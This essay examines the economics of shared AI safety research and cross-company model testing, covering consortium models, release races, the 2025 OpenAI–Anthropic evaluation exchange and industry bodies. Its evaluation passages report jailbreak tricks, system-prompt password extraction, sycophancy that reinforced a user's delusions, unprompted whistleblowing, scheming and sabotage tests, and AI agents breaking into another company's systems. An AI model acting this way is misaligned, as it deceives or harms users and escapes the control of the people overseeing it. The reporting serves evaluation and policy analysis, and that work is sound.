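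The research was mostly commercial. Röller and colleagues cite a count by Link in which 59% of the filings concerned production processes and 36% concerned products. Researchers could judge such ventures by spending, patents and market shares, but a consortium that prevented an accident might not change any of these.

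## What changes when the shared research is about safety rather than cost?

A company that finds a way to prevent an accident may protect its rivals as well as itself, whereas finding a cheaper way to serve its customers takes sales from those rivals. Safety research differs from cost research in three other ways that affect who joins a consortium: most of the harm from an accident would fall on the public, safety can help sell a product, and a developer with better safety knowledge may release its models sooner.

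### When one company's accident harms the others

In the earlier market of three developers, A and B refused to admit C, the weakest, because each would have lost 78. Suppose joining would also teach C safety methods that lower its chance of a serious accident by ten percentage points, and such an accident would cost A and B 1,000 each. A and B would each gain 100 from C's greater safety, which is more than the 78 they would lose, so they would admit C. Members of a safety consortium may therefore most want to teach a weak applicant, even though it would be a poor partner in cost research.

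When an accident at one company harms the others, outsiders also have a new way to free-ride. They benefit when members' models become safer, even if they never learn how the members did it. In the earlier illustration without competition, every company joined if the venture kept its results secret. Suppose the results still stay secret, but an accident at any company would harm all of them equally. Each unit of safety knowledge that a company holds is then worth b to every company in the industry.

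If five of six companies are members, the sixth would earn 648 by joining and 625.5 by staying out, so all six join. If six of seven are members, the seventh would earn 1,200.5 by joining and 1,296.5 by staying out, so it stays out. The limit is six members, compared with three when every result leaks. In an industry with a handful of leading developers, shared accidents alone would not keep any of them out.

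Companies that fear an accident that would harm them all may still do too little to prevent it. In an early account from 2019, Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care but each expects to gain by cutting corners. If one company spends less on safety to finish sooner, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to spend less too. They can all end up in the same relative positions as before, but with more dangerous systems.

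Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier. Two are the shared downside and low exposure described earlier. The others are trust between developers, a large shared gain from cooperating, and a small advantage from cheating on those who cooperate. They assume that being first is worth a good deal, but accept that it may not be, since a company that enters later can use the leader's research and knows more about the market and the regulations.

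### Can danger make companies more willing to join?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) find in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that danger can make companies more willing to join an agreement. They study a pledge by companies to give part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so companies have less reason to neglect safety to win.

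The analysis builds on a model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely is worth 1 to the winner. In the main example, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5 to a company that loses.

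Their formulas give two companies in this example a 23% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 each. If both pledge to give away the whole windfall, neither gains by winning, so both choose full safety. Each company's payoff is then the value it places on the donations, and both will sign the pledge if that value is at least 0.58. With five companies, the chance of disaster rises to 45% and each company's expected payoff falls to 0.33, so they will sign if they value the donations at least that much.

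The result depends on the pledge taking effect only if every competitor signs, a rule that an ordinary consortium lacks. Under this rule, no company can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. The signatories also pledge profits but do not share research. Still, this is the only model in this section in which companies decide whether to join.

If a consortium will go ahead anyway, greater danger makes its research more valuable to both members and outsiders. In the earlier illustration, the size of the largest stable venture doesn't depend on b, the value of a unit of knowledge, so doubling b wouldn't change the number of members.

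Greater danger does encourage companies to join when joining brings a fixed loss, such as from capability leakage. Suppose that five of six companies are members and 60% of their safety results leak to the sixth. The sixth would gain 2.5 by joining, so a capability leakage loss ℓ of 5 would keep it out. If safety knowledge becomes twice as valuable, companies do twice as much research and the gain from joining rises fourfold to 10, so the sixth company joins despite the loss.

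### The public bears most of the harm

In the opening example, neither company's accounts included the harm to the public, and it can be difficult to make companies pay for such harm. Askell and colleagues point out that some of it, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, is too diffuse to blame on one company. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company or insurer could pay, and a company may then give it too little weight.

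Harm to the public changes the optimal number of consortium members, but it does not change what a company gains by joining unless the company has to pay for that harm. In the five-firm example with γ at 20, total surplus was 30 lower with five members than with four. If the fifth company's entry spared the public an expected loss of more than 30, the optimum would rise from four to five. Membership would still stop at three, so the shortfall would grow from one member to two. Shared research could instead lower the optimum if it led members to release dangerous models sooner.

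How much would a company have to pay for its interests to match society's? Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, answer this for a company deciding whether to release an AI system that may be unsafe. Let D be the total cost of an accident to society and C the benefit that customers receive for each unit of profit from a safe system. The right liability is then

$$L = \frac{D}{1+C}.$$

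Suppose that a safe system earns the company 100 and benefits customers by another 100, and that an accident costs society 1,000. If the company's liability is 200 and it has one chance to release, it will do so whenever the risk that the system is unsafe is below one third. Releasing benefits society only if that risk is below one sixth. A liability of 500 would lower the company's limit to one sixth. Liability for the full 1,000 would make the company too cautious, because it ignores the benefit to customers.

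This formula concerns the decision to release, but liability would also affect whether companies join the research. A company that must pay for more of the damage from its own accidents gains more from research that prevents them. Askell and colleagues argue similarly that drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make them bear more of the cost of failure.

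### When safety helps to sell the product

If customers can tell which products are safer, they will pay more for them. Safety research then resembles cost research, because a company that shares its results gives up a market advantage. A company with a safety lead therefore gains less from joining, and members have a reason to refuse newcomers.

Customers can judge some kinds of safety better than others. A business will notice if its chatbot insults people or gives bad legal advice. It can't practically check whether a model might help someone make a weapon, and waiting to see what goes wrong works poorly for rare disasters. Askell and colleagues compare the problem to judging the safety of aviation software. Developers therefore have more to lose in the market by sharing ways to prevent everyday errors than by sharing ways to prevent catastrophes.

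Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes spending to reduce a language model's everyday errors. One provider sells access to the language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. It lowers the firms' costs, but its mistakes damage their reputations or bring penalties. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before they compete for customers. Tsoy studies how much the provider and firms spend on safety, not whether they join joint research, and none of them share research.

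Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. For example, under Tsoy's market formula with 10,000 customers and a substitutability of 0.5, two firms whose products are partial substitutes each earn 576. Extra safety training costs a firm 250 and lowers its unit cost, including the expected cost of accidents, from 0.4 to 0.3.

If only one firm pays for the training, its profit before that expense rises to 860 and its rival's falls to 514. The rival then gains by paying for the training too, which brings both firms' profits to 784 before the expense. Each is left with 534 after paying for the training, less than it had at the start. Their customers get more reliable service and lower prices.

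As in the earlier result for low spillovers, neither firm would pay for the training if the two set their safety budgets together, because each firm's training helps only itself and takes sales from the other. A consortium that set its members' safety budgets could therefore reduce spending on the kinds of safety that customers notice, even though each member would welcome the agreement.

The provider, by contrast, may spend too little on training, because the training benefits every firm that uses the model and the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees. OpenAI and Anthropic are in this position when they sell access to their models. But Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it doesn't show how competition between AI developers would change this result.

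### Two companies deciding when to release

Safety knowledge also affects when companies release their AI systems. Choi and colleagues model two companies, each with a system that may be unsafe. The companies cannot pay to make their systems safer and share no research, but the model is still useful here because it shows when a company would wait for the result of a safety test.

A company can release its system in the first of two periods, or test it internally and decide in the second whether to release it. Release reveals whether the system is safe, and if it isn't, the company pays for the damage and withdraws the system. The internal test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one.

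Companies that enter at the same time split the market equally. If one enters earlier with a safe system, it keeps more than half the market after the other arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this first-mover advantage. An early entrant collects data from users, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch. Developers build their systems in similar ways, so the risks may also be correlated, with one system more likely to be unsafe if the other is.

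The table applies their formulas to three cases and gives each company's expected profit over both periods. The whole market is worth 100 per period to a company with a safe system, and an accident would cost a company 100 if it had the market to itself. In the cases with a perfect test, each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe and an early entrant keeps 80% of the market. In the case with an imperfect test, the chance is 60%, an early entrant keeps 60% of the market, and the test catches three quarters of unsafe systems.

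| | Both wait | Releases early, alone | Waits while the other releases | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated risks, perfect test | 34.9 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| Identical risks, perfect test | 22.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 17.5 |
| Identical risks, imperfect test | 6.9 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |

If the test is perfect, a company learns nothing from releasing early that it could not learn by waiting. Releasing early also loses the company 10 on average in the first period, because it has a 45% chance of earning 100 and a 55% chance of losing 100. The two companies would earn the most in total if both waited.

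If the risks are identical, however, each company does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. It earns 26.0 instead of 22.5 if the other waits, and 17.5 instead of 9.0 if the other releases early. Both therefore release early and end up worse off than if both had waited, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

If the risks are unrelated, a company loses by releasing early on its own. But it should release if it expects its rival to, because two companies that enter together split the market and the expected loss, so each loses only 5. As a result, either both companies wait, or both release because each fears missing out.

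### Why similar technology makes a race more likely

A head start matters only if both systems turn out to be safe, because a company with the only safe system will have the market to itself anyway. The chance that both are safe is 20% when their risks are unrelated and 45% when their risks are identical, because then if one is safe the other must be.

Let u be the chance that a system is unsafe, f the share of the market that an early entrant keeps, and ρ the correlation between the risks, from 0 to 1. With a perfect test and equal weight on the two periods, the value of a head start, as a fraction of one period's profit, is

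$$(1-u)(1-u+\rho u)\left(f-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

In the example, this is worth 6.1 when the risks are unrelated and 13.5 when they are identical. The companies will race if it exceeds the expected loss of 10, may race if it is between 5 and 10, and will wait if it is less than 5.

### When companies wait for a rival to go first

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, where neither company wants to release first. The internal test misses a quarter of unsafe systems, so a company would learn more by watching what happens when its rival releases. A company that waits while the other releases earns 16.0, because it avoids the early risk and enters only if its rival's system, and therefore its own, is safe. Each company ends up earning 6.9, for a total of 13.8. If at least one had released, they would have earned 20 in total.

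Waiting is a failure here only from the companies' point of view. If a safe system benefits customers as much as it benefits the companies, society is better off with both companies waiting when an accident would cost more than about 237 in total, of which the companies pay 100. More generally, Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do very great harm, society does best if nobody releases early, unless the second period matters considerably more than the first.

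When risks are imperfectly correlated, a company may receive conflicting evidence about its system, and a company with a better test has less need to learn from a rival's mistakes. Suppose that each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the correlation is 0.5, and one system passes its company's test but the rival's system fails in public. If the test catches half of unsafe systems, the system that passed now has a 63% chance of being unsafe, and the company should not release it. If the test catches three quarters, the chance is 46%, and the company expects to profit from releasing it.

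Choi and colleagues also work out how the problem changes as the danger grows, assuming that an accident costs a company as much as a safe system would earn it. Companies may race when the risk is lower. As the risk rises, they become more likely to wait for each other, and above about 73% neither would release early even if they decided together. More similar technology makes racing more likely where racing is the problem, and it generally makes waiting more likely where waiting is the problem, because a company can learn more from its rival. A company may wait even when the risks are unrelated, hoping that its rival's system will fail and leave it the whole market.

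These results suggest that companies gain most from better joint testing when they would delay a release to see the result. In the last row of the table, each company that waits would make a profit of 20 instead of 6.9 if the test were perfect, and neither would need to watch the other fail. But when the risks are identical and the test is already perfect, the companies release before using it.

If a consortium's members all used the same safety methods, their systems could also become more alike. The methods might make every system safer, but any fault they missed would be more likely to appear in all the systems. According to the model, this similarity would strengthen the incentive to race when a head start is valuable.

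### Does better safety knowledge speed up development?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how fast companies develop AI, not whether they join shared research. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all three stand to gain. In the main scenario, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate, so the results are useful mainly as comparisons.

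Companies in this model respond to better safety knowledge by speeding up. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the pace of development stayed the same. Instead, the companies raise capability research to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements in the paper, faster development cancels 26% to 34% of the gain in safety. On these figures, sharing safety findings would still lower the risk, but by less than a member might expect from the research alone.

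Requiring every company to spend more on safety has a similar effect. If safety takes 25% of computing power instead of 5%, the companies put all the rest into capability research and the risk falls to 54%. The model somewhat exaggerates this response because it assigns no value to serving customers during the period it covers.

One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. To reach the pace that would be best for them together, each company would have to cut capability research to 0.06% of its computing power. If only one does so, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three do so, the risk falls to 6%, so one company acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring.

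The other two keep going because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market. The 27% does not measure what one company would achieve by joining a safety consortium, since a member can share its safety findings without slowing down.

The paper also considers what would happen if every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities. Capability leakage hurts a company that reveals more than its rivals do, but if every company revealed everything, none could get ahead. They would then have no reason to race, and all three would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real exchanges would fall well short of this, because companies publish late, keep some research private, and also face foreign rivals.

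In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can race, or they can "pace" by holding capabilities at the level that existing safety knowledge makes safe. When the danger from exceeding that level is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When the danger is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies that stay within the safe limit give up less growth. Suppose two equal companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and by 5% if both kept to a safe limit that advances half as fast. Racing would be better for them only if the risk of disaster were below 5% a year. If the safe limit advanced at 80% of full speed, their profits would grow by 8% a year within it, and racing would be better only if the risk were below 2%. But faster safety progress never rules out racing,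 because racing remains an equilibrium when the danger is low enough.

Companies develop faster as safety improves in both models, although this result seems to conflict with the finding that they use better safety knowledge to speed up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can speed up without adding risk if they stay within the safe limit. The three-company model has no such limit, and its companies accept some extra danger in return for speed. Neither paper lets companies pool their research to advance safety knowledge, so neither shows how many would agree to pool it.

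Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. If a rival sees a new capability only after a delay, a company can build a larger lead before the rival responds. Joint testing of unreleased models could reveal new capabilities to rivals sooner and so make pacing easier to sustain.

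## Who has taken part in joint safety testing of AI models so far?

Rival AI developers have published one round of tests of each other's models, all of which had already been released. No two rivals are known to have tested each other's unreleased models. The outsiders who have examined models before release were from governments and specialist evaluators. Several companies have also joined or planned organizations that share warnings or write standards, but this work reveals less about a new model than testing it would.

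### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two companies, which were the only participants, showed each other their results to avoid misunderstandings, then published them on the same day in August.

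Each company tested the other's models through the public API, as any paying customer could, except that both relaxed some of the safety filters around their models so that the tests would measure the models themselves. Anthropic did not see the private text in which OpenAI's reasoning models (o3 and o4-mini) work through a problem before answering, so it had to drop the tests that depend on that text. This limited access kept capability leakage (ℓ) small. The exchange shows that two close competitors will test each other when ℓ is near zero, but it is weak evidence about what they would do with unreleased models.

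OpenAI first tested whether the Claude models would obey a business's hidden instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, the instructions contained a password and the user tried various tricks to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when users pressed them to break other hidden instructions, but that test was easier for them because OpenAI's staff had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models.

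OpenAI next tested jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving prohibited content. It disguised each of 60 prohibited questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating or encoding the text. An automated grader scored the Claude models a little below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read a large sample of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes. One real weakness was that both Claude models would answer some harmful questions if the user asked how people had done such things in the past, a trick that o3 resisted better.

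The companies' models also made different kinds of mistakes. On questions meant to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also invented more facts. In tests for scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden aim), o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

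### What Anthropic found

Anthropic automated most of its testing. A version of Claude played the user in invented situations, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped most readily with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack or making drugs, when their hidden instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious still. However, o3's caution also led it to wrongly refuse requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

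Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model first advised a simulated user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions a few turns later. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. All the models also occasionally reported wrongdoing without being told to. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water during a drought and emailed journalists when executives tried to restore supplies to luxury hotels at the expense of slums.

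Bowman and colleagues conclude that none of the six models was severely misaligned, and that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models. Their detailed results support the second conclusion better for o3 than for o4-mini, which did worse than the Claude models on several measures, including cooperation with misuse. Even o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models when a second automated tester looked for harmful answers without a list of scenarios.

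Both companies warned against precise comparisons, with good reason. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using software tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the set-up was unfamiliar. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's in a test of whether a model could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Most of that difference probably arose because Anthropic's software did not preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.

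A developer that is skilled at testing can still test a rival's model poorly if its access is limited. OpenAI could have improved Anthropic's tests of OpenAI models by lending engineers and showing the models' private reasoning, but it would have had to reveal more to a competitor.

### What the two companies gained

The exercise seems to have confirmed known problems more than it revealed new ones. OpenAI said that the problems Anthropic found generally matched those it was already working on. It valued Anthropic's scenarios on less conventional subjects, such as whistleblowing, and thought that shared testing software would make another round easier. Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its own models and found ways to improve its tests. Both companies later released models that they described as better on some of these problems, but this is not good evidence that the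 exchange worked, since both were already trying to fix those problems.

According to Bowman and colleagues, designing a scenario to test how models act on their own involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all. Two laboratories' tests of this kind are therefore likely to overlap only partly.

Anthropic's researchers expect closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of the company's safety work, because these take a lot of organising and often require expertise in another company's models. They think publishing test materials is easier to extend to many developers. Anthropic has published several sets, including a test for sabotage, and any developer can run these on its own models without joining a joint exercise. Other companies could also read about the methods and failures in the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published in August 2025 on their tests of each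 other's models. The reports were free, and reading them didn't require companies to expose their own models to a competitor.

### The agreement that the companies probably did not sign

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed an agreement in 2026 that would have provided for a similar exchange. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, describes the agreement as legally binding and says the companies and their lawyers had discussed it earlier in the year. The talks may therefore have ended before Rai described them as continuing.

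Ehsan's claim that the developers dropped the deal is based on The AI Daily Brief, a podcast that summarized the reporting and described the reasons as unknown. If the claim is right, the developers failed to sign an agreement that would have required little more access than they had given each other in 2025. Nobody has established that capability leakage was the reason.

Ehsan offers several explanations of his own. One is that revealing a model's failures hurts its developer immediately, while the benefit to safety is spread widely. Another is that a tester could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. The promise not to keep data would have addressed this risk if each company trusted the other to honour it.

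Ehsan's third explanation is liability. Elon Musk has also proposed that competitors test each other's models, and said that a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. Ehsan infers that a company can avoid creating a record of such a warning by refusing the tests. But the same liability would give a company that accepted the tests a strong reason to act on a warning, which is much of the point of testing.

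According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Musk proposed testing models before release. This would go further than anything OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have discussed. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, also praised cross-testing. Neither endorsement committed a company to hand over an unreleased model.

### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

The longest-running body of this kind is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) names the founders as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and reports that they called on other companies to join. The forum's website still lists all four as members. The forum's tasks are to identify good practice, support standards, advance research, and help companies, governments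 and researchers share information.

Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* summarises the conditions for joining the Forum. A member must develop and deploy "frontier" models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work. The Forum sets its own definition of a frontier model, which is roughly one more capable than existing models. Membership was not open in the economists' sense, because a company that wanted to join could fail to qualify. The requirement to contribute is aimed at free-riders. The criteria alone don't show whether a frontier developer missing from the list of members failed to qualify or chose not to join.

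In March 2025, the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information on risks peculiar to frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting training data; threats, such as an attacker's identity or signs of a cyberattack; and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* defines these as abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, including offensive hacking, acting autonomously and helping with chemical or biological weapons.

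These categories differ in what they would reveal to a competitor. A warning about a jailbreak alerts other members to an attack they may also face and reveals little about how to build a better model. A report that a new model can hack into well-defended networks also reveals how good the model is. A company can therefore be diligent about sharing the first kind of information while holding back the second. The Forum's agreement allows this because it is voluntary, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* makes clear a year later.

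The exchange is also private. In testimony in June 2026, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), distinguished between what it publishes on its website and a separate channel for information on capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. Outsiders can read the published advice but don't get the warnings shared among participants. In the earlier illustration without competition, keeping some results inside the group persuaded more companies to join.

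Privacy also makes the arrangement hard to judge. A commenter on a discussion site notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The commenter also sees an advantage in privacy, since a company's lawyers might let its researchers send other laboratories sensitive work that they would not allow to be published.

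In an issue brief on sharing information and responding to incidents, Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to enable and encourage responsible sharing. It also suggested that a developer might brief a government agency on a new capability, or on early findings from internal attempts to break a model. None of this is joint testing, because members can warn one another about what they have found, but the agreement does not require them to let other members test their models.

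### The standards authority planned by three companies

Three of the Forum's four founders now want a body with more power. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with rivals on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The organisation's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The AI companies hoped in September to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

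OpenAI's statement confirms the collaboration, but most of the details come from a report by The Information that cites unnamed people. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, describes that report more fully. The proposed authority would support third-party testing before release, decide how developers should report accidents and security failures, and accredit auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made.

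It was still undecided whether the authority would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but part of the working group thought it might not have enough resources to test increasingly complex models. Some wanted to add more tests to CAISI's, and nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. The decision affects capability leakage, because members reveal little about their unreleased models if the authority only writes standards, but if it tests those models, its staff will know what each member is about to release and the companies will need to trust it with that knowledge.

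Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* describes plans from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that all called for independent testing before release and a single standards body, but differed on how much power the federal government should have.

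Membership rules were also unsettled. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. The authority would set the criteria for which models need evaluation, and these developers could fall under its standards later if their models became capable enough.

Meta's chief executive opposed the government-backed version of the authority, and the companies planning the private version did not expect to evaluate Meta's models at first. Neither of the usual explanations for an outsider, exclusion or free-riding, clearly fits. Being exempt from a test is different from being refused membership, and there is no report that Meta applied. Whether Meta would be free-riding depends on whether it would use the authority's standards and test results.

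Microsoft helped found the Forum but is not one of the three companies behind the authority, and the reports don't explain why. A company can belong to one body without helping to create the other, so counting its memberships is a poor way to measure how willing it is to cooperate.

### Testing through a government institute

A tester shared by several companies can examine their unreleased models without showing them to rivals. In the clearest example, from December 2024, the American and British government AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this a joint evaluation because the two institutes worked together, though OpenAI was the only developer involved.

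The institutes had access for a limited period and ran separate but complementary tests. They gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1, and later published an overview and a more detailed technical report. OpenAI could act on the results first, while its competitors learned only what the institutes chose to publish, after o1 was available to everyone. This gave a rival less time to exploit what it learned than if OpenAI had invited Anthropic to do the testing.

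We can't infer from this arrangement which developers would accept a mandatory common tester. OpenAI agreed to let governments that do not sell AI models test one model for a limited period. In late 2026 the American approach was still largely voluntary. Tam, in *United States*, describes a federal framework for cybersecurity evaluations that relies on companies' cooperation, while congressional bills to require testing before release have not become law.

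### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators can have deeper access than API customers. "Embedded" evaluators work inside a developer, and Rai reports that OpenAI has said it would support giving them access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report. OpenAI made an agreement with four outside evaluators in November.

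If several rivals hired the same one of these evaluators, they would share a tester. The proposed rule against working at two companies at once would reduce leakage, but it would also stop an evaluator from directly comparing different companies' unreleased models.

The companies also bargained over what evaluators could publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said the account did not describe all its discussions accurately, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish.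 With new firms, it kept the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, examined what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

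OpenAI then redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. The two evaluators stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. No law obliges a company to invite evaluators back, so an evaluator may soften a report even when the company never asks it to. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, made a similar point to Reuters about the hidden downside of privileged access.

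More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The investigation of Hugging Face followed an incident, so it was not pre-release testing, but it suggests how much an evaluator can depend on a company's goodwill, even with staff on the premises.

### The White House accord

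The widest group of companies signed the document that committed them to the least. In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The one-page accord lists four safety measures, including independent evaluation. It does not specify how to carry out the evaluations, Reuters reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

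Meta and Nvidia signed even though their chief executives had opposed a new federal regulator. They may have objected to what the regulator would do rather than to evaluation itself, or they may have signed because the accord required very little of them. A company could hire its own evaluator, agree its own terms, share nothing with the other five, and still say it had kept to the accord. The six signatures are therefore good evidence that large developers accept outside evaluation in principle, but not that any of the six would test an unreleased model jointly with the others.

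### Reasons for staying out, and objections to joining

Few companies have explained publicly why they are not part of a joint arrangement. Zuckerberg has come closest. According to Fladgate's summary of the debate in September 2026, he argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. He claims that Meta would take care whatever the others did, so he is not admitting to free-riding. His argument is about pace, so it would not rule out sharing test results. It is weakest for harm to the public, because most of that harm does not show up in a developer's own finances.

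李 reports that some people in the industry fear the planned authority could become a barrier to entry and leave competitors, especially developers of open models, without a say in the standards. Ehsan makes a related criticism of cross-testing between OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that two leading companies that certify each other could make it harder for others to enter the market without making anyone much safer. Large companies can also bear the fixed cost of compulsory testing more easily than small ones. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said the companies' request for an antitrust exemption might be "moat digging".

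These criticisms describe two harms that need different remedies. Letting smaller developers join would help if the leaders write standards to suit themselves, but not if the tests are too expensive for a small company. The plan to leave less capable models out of the first evaluations would reduce this cost, but it wouldn't give smaller developers a say in the standards.

Bill Gates has a different objection, that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Stan also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics. The companies answer, in part, that they asked for federal oversight first and did not get it. That explains why they turned to a private body but doesn't show that it will restrain them, particularly since its enforcement powers are still undefined. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond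 to worries about risk by creating new organisations that may not solve the problem.

It is reasonable to suspect that these bodies protect the leading companies, but this is not yet confirmed. In the models of exclusive membership, members profit by keeping valuable research from competitors, but the companies have so far pooled little research of that kind. The 2025 results were public, and the Forum's private warnings mostly concern dangers, not ways to make a better or cheaper product. The authority could still favour its founders through its standards, for example by requiring tests that only they can run, but nobody can check this until it publishes the standards.

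The table lists the arrangements and the companies in each. "Before release" refers to access to models that the developer has not yet released.

| Arrangement | Companies taking part | What they share or agree to | Before release? | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual tests, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Results of tests on each other's models | No | Both published results in August 2025 |
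| Proposed testing agreement, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | API access, with no retention of data | No | Probably abandoned |
| Frontier Model Forum | Founders: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | No joint testing required | Members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Standards would cover it; direct testing undecided | Planned in September 2026 |
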